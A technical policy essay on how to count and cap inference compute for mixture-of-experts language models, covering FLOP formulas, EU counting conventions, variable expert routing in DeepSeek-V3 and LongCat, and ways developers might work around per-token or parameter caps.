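If a model's reasoning depends on how much it computes for each token, a regulator could cap that computation directly. The number of FLOPs per token is usually about twice the number of active parameters, but it can be higher. Attention over a long text and running the same weights several times on one token both add arithmetic without using more weights.

### The formula, term by term

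In an appendix to their scaling-law paper, Abnar and colleagues estimate the FLOPs for one token in a transformer whose layers are all MoE layers. Their figures are for training, which includes a backward pass to correct the weights, so they charge six FLOPs for most weights. Running a trained model takes only the forward pass, at two FLOPs per weight. With that change the estimate becomes:

F = n(8d² + 4dt + 6kdw + 2dE) + 2dV

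Here n is the number of layers, d the length of a token's vector, and t the number of tokens in the context. Each token passes through k of the E experts in a layer. The inner width of an expert is w, and V is the vocabulary size.

The term 8d² is the FLOPs used to multiply by the four attention matrices. Three of them turn the token's vector into a query, a key and a value, and the fourth converts the result of attention back into the model's usual format. The term 4dt comes from attention over the context, in which the processor multiplies the query by every token's stored key to get a weight for each token, then takes the weighted sum of the stored values. The chosen experts account for 6kdw, since each has three matrices of d by w. Scoring all the experts takes 2dE, and scoring every token in the vocabulary at the output takes 2dV.

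DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit this template because it has dense layers, shared experts and compressed attention matrices, so it is safer to double the parameter counts of the components given earlier. This gives 73.2 billion FLOPs per token, excluding attention over the context, including 40.9 billion for the routed experts, 22.8 billion for the attention matrices and 0.2 billion for the routers. The usual figure of 74 billion comes from rounding to 37 billion active parameters before doubling.

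The template is less accurate for attention over the context. It assumes that a layer's attention heads, which each do their own comparison, are together as wide as the token's vector. DeepSeek-V3's heads are together much wider. For each earlier token, each of its 128 heads multiplies 192 numbers and then averages 128, which takes 2 × 128 × (192 + 128) = 81,920 FLOPs per layer, or 5.0 million over 61 layers. The template's 4d per layer would give a total of 1.7 million.

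Even this figure depends on the software. DeepSeek-V3 stores earlier tokens in a compressed form. The software can expand them into full keys and values and store those, or it can convert the query so that the heads work directly on the compressed form. The second method moves much less data, but for each earlier token, each head then uses 576 numbers to compute the attention score and 512 to compute the weighted sum, instead of 192 and 128. This raises the computation to 17 million FLOPs per earlier token. Both methods produce the same output apart from rounding errors.

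| Earlier tokens in the context | FLOPs per token, expanded form | FLOPs per token, compressed form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 billion | 73 billion |
| 1,000 | 78 billion | 90 billion |
| 4,000 | 93 billion | 141 billion |
| 16,000 | 153 billion | 345 billion |
| 128,000 | 713 billion | 2,248 billion |

In DeepSeek-V3, attention over the context takes more arithmetic than all the weights together once there are more than about 14,700 earlier tokens, even in the form that needs less arithmetic. A cap of 100 billion FLOPs per token would allow the model to continue a text of 5,000 tokens but not one of 6,000. A regulator who wants to limit the model and not the length of its documents would have to count FLOPs at a fixed context length or leave out the context term. Leaving it out would let developers add attention arithmetic without it counting toward the cap.

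### Conventions that change the count

Researchers do not always count the same operations as FLOPs. Abnar's group compared their formula with the shortcut of six FLOPs per active parameter at a context of 2,048 tokens and found close agreement. Wan and colleagues, who trained with a context of 8,192 tokens, argue that the shortcut systematically undercounts operations. The designs they sampled used 7 to 17 FLOPs per active parameter.

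The two papers also count attention over the context differently. One counts the full context for every token. The other counts half as much, which is right on average over a text because early tokens have little before them. Wan's paper counts six FLOPs per parameter and calls the result forward FLOPs, although six is the usual count for the forward and backward passes together. A rule that took its definition from one paper and its number from another could be wrong by a factor of three.

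A FLOP count excludes the input embedding, because looking up a row in a table takes no multiplications. It includes the output head, which adds 1.9 billion FLOPs per token for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's model card for its gpt-oss open-weight models treats parameters the same way, counting the output matrix as active and leaving out the input table. The smaller gpt-oss model has 3.6 billion active parameters on this convention, and including the table would raise that by 16%, to 4.2 billion. For DeepSeek-V3 the difference is under 3%. Wan's group leaves embeddings out of its parameter counts, and the FLOP formula in the main text also omits the output layer.

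Papers also disagree about how to count the router's work. Multiplying by the router's matrix takes two FLOPs per weight, as with any matrix. In *MoRE*, Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026) count six at inference and 14 in training, and Abnar's group also counts 14 in training, to include the work of routing tokens as well as scoring experts. At six per weight, DeepSeek-V3's total rises from 73.2 billion to 73.7 billion FLOPs per token. The choice hardly matters for a model with 256 experts per layer, but it would for one with thousands.

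### A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines its proposed cap on inference in enough detail to apply it to an MoE model. Every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems would limit the computation that goes into any output, initially to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed of computation, initially to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The limits would apply to the companies that create and host models, not to users.

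His definitions start from what he calls a compute causal graph. For a given output, the graph contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. Output Compute is all the computation in this graph, including the training of every network involved. The Inference Compute Rate is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the previous output.

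For DeepSeek-V3, the graph would contain the eight routed experts that processed a token in each MoE layer, along with the router's scores for the other 248, because a different score could have selected a different expert. But the 248 idle experts did no arithmetic, so they add no FLOPs. At 74 billion FLOPs per token, the cap on speed allows about 1.35 billion tokens a second. If a regulator counted all 671 billion parameters instead, it would allow about 75 million. At 100 tokens a second per conversation, those limits correspond to 13.5 million and 750,000 simultaneous conversations.

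The cap on total computation would almost never affect inference with a model of this size, because a single output would need more than 10¹⁶ tokens to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

For everyday use, Aguirre suggests treating the Inference Compute Rate of a network running at a steady rate as roughly the total speed of its cluster. He equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, his threshold for reporting, with about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the cap would correspond to about 100,000 of them. This is easy to check, since an inspector only has to count chips, but it ignores sparsity. A cluster has the same rated speed whether it runs DeepSeek-V3 or a dense model with 671 billion parameters, even though the dense model needs 18 times as much arithmetic for each token.

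Cluster speed also counts time the processors spend waiting for data. If a cluster rated at 10²⁰ FLOP/s achieved only a tenth of that while generating text with DeepSeek-V3, its rating would put it at the cap while it produced 135 million tokens a second. Cluster speed also combines the work for everyone sharing the hardware, whereas the causal graph for one customer's answer would normally leave the other customers out. The approximation therefore limits the size of a data centre, whereas the definition limits what goes into a particular series of outputs. Under the plan, companies would move from the approximation to the definition, beginning with good-faith estimates and eventually attaching cryptographically attested totals to each output.

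Both versions limit how much computation an AI system does in an hour, but not how much it does per token. Speed in FLOP/s is FLOPs per token multiplied by tokens per second, so a developer could do ten times as much arithmetic per token and still comply by processing tokens at a tenth of the rate.

### How the European Commission counts operations

European law already requires developers of MoE models to estimate FLOPs, but for training rather than inference. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers two methods. A provider can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. Or it can work from the architecture, multiplying the number of passes during training by the number of operations in each forward and backward pass.

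The annex then gives the shortcut C ≈ 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, but only for some large dense language models. It never mentions MoE models, so a provider of one has to use the general rule and count the operations performed. That count leaves out idle experts.

Whether the calculation uses active or total parameters can decide a model's legal status. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If pre-training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, using all 671 billion parameters gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the 10²⁵ at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Using the 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The Commission's guidelines are not binding on providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission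 says it will base its enforcement on them.

A footnote restricts the shortcut to models large enough for the computation spent on attention over the context to be negligible. It compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the context length, a test that practically every language model passes. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the 2020 paper that the guidelines cite, instead compares the length of the model's vectors with a twelfth of the context length. By that measure DeepSeek-V3 passes at 4,000 tokens of context and fails at 128,000. A rule on inference that copied the footnote would leave out attention, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in long conversations.

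Other parts of the annex would transfer better to inference. Providers must count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer could not lower the count by switching to a coarser number format. They need not count calculations that the software repeats only to save memory. Similarly, a rule on inference could count DeepSeek-V3's attention in the form that needs fewer operations, whichever form the operator runs.

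The permitted error of 30% is less suitable for a cap. It makes little difference to a threshold that separates models by orders of magnitude, but under a cap of 37 billion active parameters, it would admit a model with 48 billion.

Some providers already have to count inference under these rules. If a company trains a model on synthetic text that is not publicly accessible, the European Commission expects the company to count the forward passes that generated the text, including those for samples it discarded.

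### The case for counting operations

The main advantage of active FLOPs is that they measure what seems to matter most for reasoning on a single token, if the experiments of Jelassi, Nakamura and their colleagues are a good guide. A FLOP count also includes computation that a parameter count misses. When parts of a model share weights, the model does more arithmetic than its number of parameters implies, which Abnar's group describes as a kind of negative sparsity. A cap on FLOPs covers this extra arithmetic because every pass through the weights counts towards it, whereas a cap on active parameters leaves it out.

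FLOPs can also be summed across models that process different numbers of tokens, where adding parameter counts is not very informative. For example, a service may use one model to draft several tokens, a second to check them and a third to screen the answer. Combined with a quota on tokens, a cap on FLOPs per token would limit the computation for a task in the same unit that the AI Act uses for training.

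In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer FLOP and FLOP/s as regulatory triggers over measures such as memory operations per second. They consider such measures useful for secondary checks but too complex and variable to serve as a clear and consistent trigger. Their argument concerns a mechanism for halting large training runs and applies only partly to inference, because training usually keeps processors busy with arithmetic, whereas during text generation they often wait for memory. Still, anyone with the configuration file can calculate a model's FLOPs at a given context length without knowing the hardware or the batch.

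### Adding experts under the cap

Suppose DeepSeek had to keep its current number of FLOPs per token and responded by giving each MoE layer 2,560 routed experts instead of 256, still using eight per token. The model would grow from 671 billion parameters to about 6.6 trillion. The experts' arithmetic would not change, and the only extra work would be scoring ten times as many experts. At two FLOPs per router weight, this would add 1.9 billion FLOPs per token to the current 73 billion, or less than 3%. Aguirre's cap would then permit 1.32 billion tokens a second instead of 1.35 billion.

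Counting six FLOPs per router weight would raise the addition to 5.7 billion FLOPs, or 8%. The developer could offset nearly all of that by sending each token to seven routed experts instead of eight, which saves 5.1 billion.

Counting routing more heavily against the cap would not help for long, because developers can build routers that need less arithmetic. Wong and colleagues first compress the token's vector from d numbers to r and score the E experts from those, so the router needs r(E + d) weights instead of dE. With r at 64, the value in most of their experiments, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 2,560 experts would need only a third of the router arithmetic that the real model does with 256. Nobody has tested this at such a size, and Wong and colleagues' own models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

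They did test what a developer gains by using the savings to add experts. They trained four pairs of models on 40 billion tokens each. The two models in a pair had almost exactly the same active FLOPs, but one had five to six times as many parameters. The third column gives perplexity, the exponential of the pretraining loss, so lower is better. TriviaQA is a test of factual questions.

| Total parameters | Experts per layer | Perplexity | TriviaQA score |
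|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29B → 1.50B | 128 → 1,536 | 14.01 → 11.96 | 16.6 → 20.2 |
| 0.36B → 1.91B | 256 → 1,792 | 14.01 → 12.66 | 16.3 → 17.1 |
| 0.66B → 3.76B | 256 → 1,792 | 12.81 → 11.92 | 18.1 → 20.8 |
| 1.27B → 7.92B | 1,024 → 8,192 | 12.43 → 11.92 | 21.7 → 22.2 |

The larger models also took no longer to read a prompt. They scored about the same or higher on the tests that the paper classes as reasoning. In the first pair, the larger model scored 63 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 56 for the smaller one. However, these tests do not require long chains of steps, so they provide little evidence about the kind of reasoning that a cap on FLOPs might restrict.

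The study also overstates how much current models would gain from a router that needs less compute. Routing takes between about a third and four fifths of the arithmetic in each MoE layer of the four baseline models, but under 1% of DeepSeek-V3's total. The comparison is still a useful test of the cap because it shows that a developer can improve a model by adding weights while hardly changing its FLOPs per token.

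### Lookup memories

An expert does arithmetic on every token routed to it. A lookup memory avoids most of this arithmetic by storing finished vectors in a table and fetching a few rows for each token. FLOPs per token then depend mainly on how many rows the model fetches, not on the table's size. The ordinary input embedding works this way, but it has only one row for each token in the vocabulary.

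In *Memory Layers at Scale* (December 2024), Berges and colleagues at Meta replaced some feed-forward blocks with much larger tables. The model turns the token's vector into a query, finds the rows whose keys match it best, and adds those rows up, giving more weight to better matches. Comparing the query with millions of keys would take a lot of arithmetic, so the researchers build each key from two halves. The model finds the best matches for each half of the query separately, then searches only among their combinations. A table with 64 million rows needs two sets of 8,000 half-keys.

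Models with these memories beat dense models that used more than twice the computation, and beat MoE models with the same computation and total parameters. The gains were largest on factual questions. On these, a model with 1.3 billion ordinary parameters and 128 billion memory parameters came close to Meta's Llama 2 7B, which took about ten times as much compute to train.

DeepSeek's version, Engram, removes the search (Cheng et al., *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). The module takes the last few tokens of the text, an N-gram, treating tokens that differ only in minor ways, such as capitalization, as identical. Several hash functions, which are fixed formulas, convert the N-gram into row numbers in large tables. The model fetches those rows and uses the current token's vector, which reflects the wider context, to set how much of the retrieved information to use. This gate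 matters because the same few words can mean different things in different texts, and two unrelated N-grams can share a row.

The researchers asked how to divide a fixed number of parameters between experts and memory, and found that a mixture did better than either extreme. They then compared a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram to an MoE model with the same total parameters and FLOPs. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on the knowledge test MMLU and 5.0 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard. In the conference version of the paper, which renames the module DSE, Cheng and colleagues explain that the early layers no longer have to reconstruct familiar phrases and names, so more of the model's depth and attention is free for harder work.

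If that explanation is right, a lookup memory adds facts and also lets the model do more with each FLOP, including reasoning, which the cap was supposed to limit. The evidence comes from one design, which the company that developed it tested at one moderate size. The comparison also holds total parameters fixed, so it measures only the gain from replacing some experts with a table. Under a cap on FLOPs alone, a developer could keep all the experts and add the table.

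Google uses a simpler kind of lookup in its Gemma 3n models, released in 2025 for phones and laptops. Each layer has its own embedding table, so the model retrieves new stored information for a token at every layer. The smaller version has about 5 billion parameters, but Google names it E2B because only about 2 billion have to be in the accelerator's memory. Google presents the design as a way to save memory, and the release does not show how much the tables alone add to capability at a fixed number of FLOPs.

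The trend in these designs is discouraging for a regulator. With a standard router, the computation needed to find the right weights grows in proportion to the number of experts. In Meta's memory it grows with the square root of the number of rows, and with hashing it does not grow at all. Because the hash addresses depend only on the text, the computer can also start fetching rows before the model uses them. Cheng and colleagues report that they could move very large tables to the host computer's ordinary memory with negligible loss of speed.

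### How far diminishing returns protect the cap

A defender of the cap can reply that adding idle weights has diminishing returns. The scaling laws support this, and the one fitted by Tian and colleagues implies a ceiling on the gain from adding experts. Wong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the rank of the router at a fixed number of FLOPs. Going from 64 experts to 8,704 reduced perplexity from 18.35 to 14.90, but the benefit levelled off before the end of that range. The largest of their four model pairs also gained least, with perplexity falling by 4% compared with 15% for the first. They suspect that a larger model needs more than 40 billion training tokens to use its extra experts, and they found that the gap widened with more data, so the smaller gain may reflect a short training run more than a real limit.

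Because adding weights brings diminishing returns, a cap on FLOPs per token still constrains a developer who can store as many weights as they like. But the right cap is hard to choose. If sparse models match dense ones that do seven times as much arithmetic, a regulator who wants to limit models to the capability of a dense model with 500 billion FLOPs per token has to set the cap at about 70 billion. That cap would also forbid many dense models that are much weaker than the sparse ones it allows.

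The number would need revision whenever developers found a better way to use idle weights. The ceiling in the leverage law applies to the kind of experts that Tian's group trained, and Engram outperformed experts with the same total parameters and FLOPs. The reply is therefore stronger when a developer only adds experts to a familiar design than when a developer finds a new kind of memory.

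## Routing that spends different amounts on different tokens

In DeepSeek-V3, the router chooses which experts process a token but not how many, so its choice does not affect the number of FLOPs. In some other designs, the number of experts also varies, which changes the active parameters and FLOPs per token. Such a model has no single per-token figure to compare with a cap. A regulator would have to say whether the cap applies to the average across tokens, the highest figure observed for any token, or the highest figure the design allows.

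### Designs in which the amount varies

*Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (2022), by Zhou and colleagues at Google, reverses the usual selection by choosing the best tokens for each expert instead of the best experts for each token. The router still scores every token-expert pair. With n tokens in a batch, E experts and an average of c experts per token, each expert processes the nc/E tokens that score highest for it. This fixes the total work in advance, while an individual token may go to many experts or to none. When c was two, most tokens went to one or two experts, about 23% went to three or four, and about 3% went to more.

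Mixture-of-Depths, which Raposo and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, varies the number of layers a token passes through. Each routed layer applies its attention and feed-forward blocks to a fixed share of the tokens, those with the highest scores, and passes the rest to the next layer unchanged. In the version that worked best, every second layer processed only 12.5% of the tokens, so the average token went through 56% of the layers. These models matched ordinary transformers trained with the same compute while using far fewer FLOPs per forward pass.

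Both designs fix the average by comparing tokens with one another, including later tokens in the same text. That works in training, but a model generating text has no later tokens to compare. Raposo's group therefore trained a small predictor that uses only the current token to guess whether it would have been selected. With a substitute like this, the average depends on the text and is no longer guaranteed.

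Threshold routing sets the number of experts for each token using only that token's router scores. In *Harder Tasks Need More Experts* (2024), Huang and colleagues turn these scores into probabilities that sum to one, then add experts from the most probable down until their combined probability passes a threshold p. A token uses only one expert if that expert's probability passes p, and many if the probabilities are nearly equal. The method beat top-2 routing by 0.7 percentage points on average with less than 90% of the active parameters.

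Threshold routing uses the most experts on a token when all N experts are equally probable, because it then takes about pN of them to reach the threshold p. In a layer with 256 experts and a threshold of 0.4, that is 103 experts. With this routing, DeepSeek-V3 could use up to 279 billion parameters on one token, even if a typical token used eight experts per layer or fewer. Huang's group added a training penalty that discourages near-equal probabilities, which makes such tokens rarer but doesn't rule them out.

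### Zero-computation experts in LongCat

The largest published models with variable routing come from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes one that has 560 billion parameters and uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion per token, with an average of about 27 billion. Each of its 28 layers has 512 ordinary experts and 256 zero-computation experts, which return the token's vector unchanged. The router always picks 12 of the 768 for each token. If it picks eight ordinary experts and four zero-computation ones, only the eight ordinary experts do any computation.

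The published range of 18.6 to 31.3 billion active parameters follows from the model's configuration. An ordinary expert has three matrices of 6,144 by 2,048, or 37.7 million weights in total, so using one more expert in every layer adds 1.06 billion active parameters. Using twelve more adds 12.7 billion, which is the difference between the two published figures. The lower figure is therefore for a token that uses no ordinary experts in any layer, and the upper figure is for one that uses 12 in every layer, though neither case has to occur in practice.

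Left to itself, training pushes the model towards ordinary experts, because they reduce the loss and the zero-computation ones do little. Meituan's engineers hold the average at eight by adding a bias to each ordinary expert's score when the router makes its picks. The bias affects only the selection, not how much weight the expert's output gets. During training, a controller adjusts it in steps based on

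Δb = μ × (1/768 − the expert's share of all picks)

where μ sets the size of the step. The target of 1/768 comes from dividing eight twelfths of the picks among 512 experts. An expert that gets less than its share becomes easier to pick, and one that gets more becomes harder to pick. After about 20 billion tokens of training, the average stayed within 1% of eight.

The number of ordinary experts used still varied a lot between tokens. Its standard deviation rose to about 3, compared with about 1.6 if 12 of the 768 experts were picked at random. To test whether this variation helps, Meituan trained a smaller model that used 4.2 to 7.0 billion parameters per token and compared it with one that always used 6 billion. The model with variable routing had a consistently lower loss for the same average computation.

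The evidence is mixed on whether the extra experts go to the hardest tokens. In the first layer, articles, prepositions, numbers and punctuation marks get fewer ordinary experts, while the last layer shows a weaker and different pattern. Across benchmarks, English text gets more ordinary experts than Chinese text or mathematics. The router learned whatever allocation lowered the training loss, which need not match what a person would call difficult.

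Meituan has kept the mechanism. LongCat-Flash-Lite, the subject of *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), has 68.5 billion parameters and uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion per token. For LongCat-2.0, released in June 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters, the evidence is a news report on the Chinese site DoNews, Yang (2026), *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*. Yang gives a range of 33 to 56 billion active parameters, with an average of about 48 billion, and attributes the variation to zero-computation experts. These figures are consistent with the model again averaging eight ordinary experts out of 12 picks, which would put the average two thirds of the way up the range. Because the model uses at least 33 billion parameters on every token, Yang's statement that simple tokens consume no computation can't be literally true.

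The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives only the average number of active parameters per token, about 48 billion. Someone checking the model against a cap of 50 billion would conclude that it complied, although its design allows up to 56 billion for a single token.

### Average, observed maximum and permitted maximum

The gap between the average and the permitted maximum depends heavily on the design:

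| Model | Lowest | Average | Highest the design permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37B | 37B | 37B |
| LongCat-Flash | 18.6B | 27B | 31.3B |
| LongCat-2.0 | 33B | 48B | 56B |
| DeepSeek-V3 with expert-choice routing (hypothetical) | 16B | 37B | 670B |

(Active parameters per token. The last row assumes an average of eight routed experts per layer and no limit on how many can take the same token.)

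A cap on average active parameters per token lets tokens that use few parameters offset tokens that use more. Under a cap of 27 billion, a LongCat-Flash token with no ordinary experts is 8.4 billion below the limit and a token at the maximum is 4.3 billion above it, so one of the former offsets about two of the latter. A developer could have the model write filler text between the hard steps of a problem and use all 12 experts on those steps.

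Padding the output with filler tokens would gain a developer little in LongCat-Flash. The hard tokens would use only 16% more parameters than the average, because attention and the other parts that always run make up most of the total. Suppose 1,000 tokens of a proof run at the maximum and 500 filler tokens run at the minimum. Computation with the weights then takes 81 trillion operations, 50% more than the 54 trillion needed for the proof alone at the average rate. A quota on tokens would also count the filler. Real filler would be less useful than in this example. If each filler token used five ordinary experts per layer instead of none, it would save only three relative to the average, so it would take four filler tokens to offset three tokens at the maximum.

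With expert-choice routing, the same trick would have a far larger effect. If the average is eight experts out of 256, one token can use all 256 as long as 31 others use none. The hypothetical DeepSeek-V3 in the table would run nearly all its 671 billion weights for that one token, while its average per token stayed at 37 billion.

Ordinary use can also lower the average without anyone deliberately writing filler. If the regulator averages over a whole service, one customer's small talk can offset another's research problem. If the average includes prompts, a long, simple document can offset a short, difficult answer. Averaging over each answer separately would prevent both, but the developer would not know whether an answer complied until it ended. The measured average also depends on the test material. An inspector who tested LongCat-Flash on mathematics would get a lower figure than one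 who used English prose.

A cap on the highest number of active parameters observed for any token avoids averaging, but the measured maximum depends on how many tokens the inspector tests and how expert counts are correlated across layers. The standard deviation of 3 experts in LongCat-Flash applies to a single layer. If each layer's count were independent of the others, highs and lows would largely cancel over 28 layers, and a token's total would have a standard deviation of only 0.6 billion parameters. Even the highest total among a million tokens would then be no more than about 30 billion. If the same tokens used more experts in every layer, the standard deviation would be 3.2 billion and many tokens would come close to 31.3 billion. The different patterns in the first and last layers suggest that the actual figure is somewhere between 0.6 and 3.2 billion. An inspector could therefore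 test many tokens, record a maximum below 31.3 billion, and still not know whether some unusual text would activate more parameters.

Anyone with the configuration file can calculate the permitted maximum without test text, and no input can push a token above it unless somebody changes the software. It is also simple to apply to LongCat, where it is about 16% above the average, a smaller gap than the 30% error that the European Commission allows in estimates of training compute. The objection is that it treats a rare possibility as normal. It would rate the expert-choice version of DeepSeek-V3 at 670 billion parameters even if no token ever used more than 60 billion.

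Developers can answer that objection by setting a ceiling on the number of experts each token can use. Zhou's group tested this in expert-choice models that averaged two experts per token. A ceiling of three did about as well as no ceiling, while a ceiling of two lowered the average score on downstream tasks by 0.8 points. This suggests that a model can keep most of the benefit of variable routing with a maximum not far above its average. The models tested were much smaller than today's, but LongCat's designers also chose a fixed ceiling of 12 experts per token.

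A cap on the maximum number of active parameters per token removes one reason to use variable routing. A developer limited to 31.3 billion active parameters could let every token use all 12 ordinary experts. Zero-computation experts would still save money, but they would no longer let the model use more parameters on its hardest tokens than the cap allows for every token.

### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

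Even with a fixed top-k, the hardware can change how much computation a token gets. Operators usually spread a layer's experts over many processors. Many implementations reserve the same number of places for every expert, because fixed sizes make the computation easier to schedule. The standard formula, which Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer used in *Switch Transformers* (2021) for a top-k of one, extends to any k:

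places per expert = c × n × k / E

Here n is the number of tokens in the batch and c is the capacity factor, which provides some slack. With 4,096 tokens and eight of 256 experts per token, as in DeepSeek-V3, the average load is 128 tokens per expert, and a capacity factor of 1.25 gives each expert 160 places. If the router assigns 200 tokens to the same expert, the layer drops 40 of those assignments, and the affected tokens continue with at most seven routed experts instead of eight. If all of a token's experts are full, the token passes through the routed part of the layer unchanged.

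Dropping can only lower the number of operations useful to a token, so a maximum calculated from the configuration still holds. But the actual number now depends on the other requests in the batch. The same sentence can get eight experts per layer in a quiet batch and fewer in a busy one, and the answer may change too. An inspector who replays a customer's request by itself might not reproduce the computation or the answer.

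Fixed places can also add arithmetic, because when an expert has fewer tokens than places, the software typically fills the rest with padding and the hardware multiplies that too. At a capacity factor of 1.25, the hardware performs 51 billion operations per token in DeepSeek-V3's routed experts, compared with 41 billion without padding. Anyone writing a rule would have to decide whether to count padding. Gale and colleagues built MegaBlocks (2022), a training system that handles different-sized groups of tokens, so that developers would not have to choose between padding and dropping tokens.

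DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens in training or in use, but other developers still have to decide whether to drop them. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists token dropping among the design choices for an open model that finished pretraining in November 2026. Partway through pretraining, the team switched to a "ragged" exchange, which lets processors send each other different numbers of tokens. The model uses eight of 384 routed experts and two shared ones on every token, so its nominal active count is fixed. An auditor would also need to know whether the software serving the model drops any assignments.

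### Inputs that unbalance the load

Training usually encourages a model to use all experts about equally, but this balances the load over typical text. Unusual text can send many tokens to the same few experts, and someone can write inputs that do this deliberately. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) that, when each expert can process only a limited number of tokens, one user's requests can change the model's output for others in the same batch. They demonstrated this in a small proof of concept, not on a commercial service.

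With a fixed top-k and no dropping, an unbalanced batch takes the same number of FLOPs but more time. Suppose an operator spreads 256 experts over 32 processors and every token in a batch picks the eight experts on one of them. That processor does all the routed work while 31 wait, so this stage can take up to 32 times as long as it would with a perfectly even load. A regulator who estimated computation from chips and running time, using a typical utilisation figure, would record a large increase in arithmetic that never happened. An exact count of operations would show no change. (Unbalanced loads also change how many distinct experts the hardware must read for each batch, which affects memory traffic.)

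If the system drops tokens when experts are overloaded, the same inputs lower the count, because both the attacker's requests and other people's lose computation. An operator under a cap on the average could then appear to have unused allowance because part of its service was working badly.

Where the number of experts varies, inputs can raise or lower it. Text routed to zero-computation experts lowers a LongCat model's average, and text that leaves a threshold router with nearly equal probabilities raises the number of experts. A cap on the permitted maximum is least affected because it doesn't depend on what users type. Under a cap on the observed maximum, a single hostile request could put an otherwise compliant operator in breach.

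### Changing top-k after release

An operator can change the permitted maximum in software. In most released MoE models, top-k is one integer in a configuration file, and the weights will run with a different one. In LongCat-Flash, an operator could also raise the average without changing top-k, by adding a large enough constant to the 512 expert biases in each layer. The router would then pick 12 ordinary experts for every token, and the average would rise from 27 to 31.3 billion active parameters. Output quality would probably hold up fairly well, because the router picked 12 ordinary experts for many tokens in training, but Meituan's report includes no test of this.

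Lowering top-k is the better-established change. Muzio, Sun and He (2024), in *SEER-MoE*, fine-tuned Mixtral 8x7B to use one expert per token instead of two and reported a 27% saving in FLOPs. Counting only the weight matrices, the saving would be 44%, but including attention over a context of about 30,000 tokens would reduce it to 27%. This matters for a cap because a developer could submit a model for inspection with a low top-k and raise it afterwards.

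Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how the model performs with more experts than it normally uses. Gu and colleagues found in *Elastic MoE* (2025) that ordinary MoE models gain very little, and that performance starts to fall rapidly after only a slight increase in the number of experts. They attribute this to the additional experts never having learned to work in those combinations. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, which rescales the mixing weights to a fixed sum, each additional expert also reduces the original eight experts' share of the total weight.

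This result is somewhat reassuring for a regulator, but it applies to models that were not trained to run with extra experts. Gu's group then changed the training so that experts were activated in more varied combinations, without using additional training compute. Performance kept improving up to two or three times the training top-k, and its peak was higher. If the same held for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, an operator could release it at eight experts and 37 billion active parameters, then run it at 16 to 24 experts, or 57 to 78 billion active parameters. The experiments do not show that the method works at that scale.

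Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method in *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025). They varied the number of active experts throughout training, so that the highest-ranked experts learned to do the basic work and lower-ranked ones added refinements. One such model performed nearly as well at each number of active experts as a separate model trained for that number. Developers would have ordinary commercial reasons to want this, since the same weights could serve both cheap and expensive products. The top-k in the released configuration would then be a poor guide to what the weights could do.

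Operators can also gain from varying the number of active experts, even if they don't find a better fixed number. Han and colleagues, in *Dynamic Experts Search* (2025), found that accuracy stayed stable as they varied this number, but that the model solved different problems at different settings. (Gu's group reported a rapid decline, perhaps because the two groups used different models and ranges.) Their method makes several attempts at a problem, keeps the number of experts constant within each attempt and varies it between attempts, then uses a verifier to choose among the results. It did better than other search methods that used the same amount of computation. Most of that computation comes from making many attempts, which a per-token cap doesn't limit, but a rule that fixed top-k would remove the variety gained by changing the number of experts.

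In *MoEs Are Stronger than You Think* (2025), Zibakhsh and colleagues at Apple keep top-k fixed but add random noise to the router, run the same token several times with different experts, and combine the predictions. They call the method a roster of experts and the general approach hyper-parallel scaling. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter MoE model matched one with 10.5 billion parameters while using 30% less computation at inference, with no additional training. Each run uses the permitted number of experts, so an inspector who checked only the configuration would find nothing wrong. A cap on FLOPs per token would limit the extra computation only if the count included every run that contributes to the token.

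If a company serves its own model, a regulator could require the software to limit the number of experts and record how many are actually used. For downloadable weights, the number in the configuration file is only a default, so a more cautious rule would rate the model at the highest top-k that still improves its measured performance. That setting should be close to the released one for an ordinary model, but could be two or three times as high for a model trained by the methods of Gu or Wang.

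## Total parameters as the unit

An operator can make each token use more weights by raising the top-k after release, but never more than the file contains. A cap on total parameters relies on that limit. It restricts the number of weights regardless of how the software uses them, so the rule has to define which numbers count as the model's weights.

### What belongs in the count

A reasonable starting rule is to count every trained parameter that the system can use to produce an answer, and to count each one only once. DeepSeek-V3's main model has 671 billion parameters. An add-on module, which operators can use to draft tokens for the main model to check, brings the total to 682.5 billion. DeepSeek's download page lists 685 billion, apparently because the file also holds second copies of the embedding and output head for the module. Under a cap of 671 billion, DeepSeek-V3 would comply only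 if the rule excluded the module. One reason to exempt the module is that drafting speeds up generation without making the model more capable. But the exemption would need a tight definition, or developers could label components that do add capability as "add-on modules".

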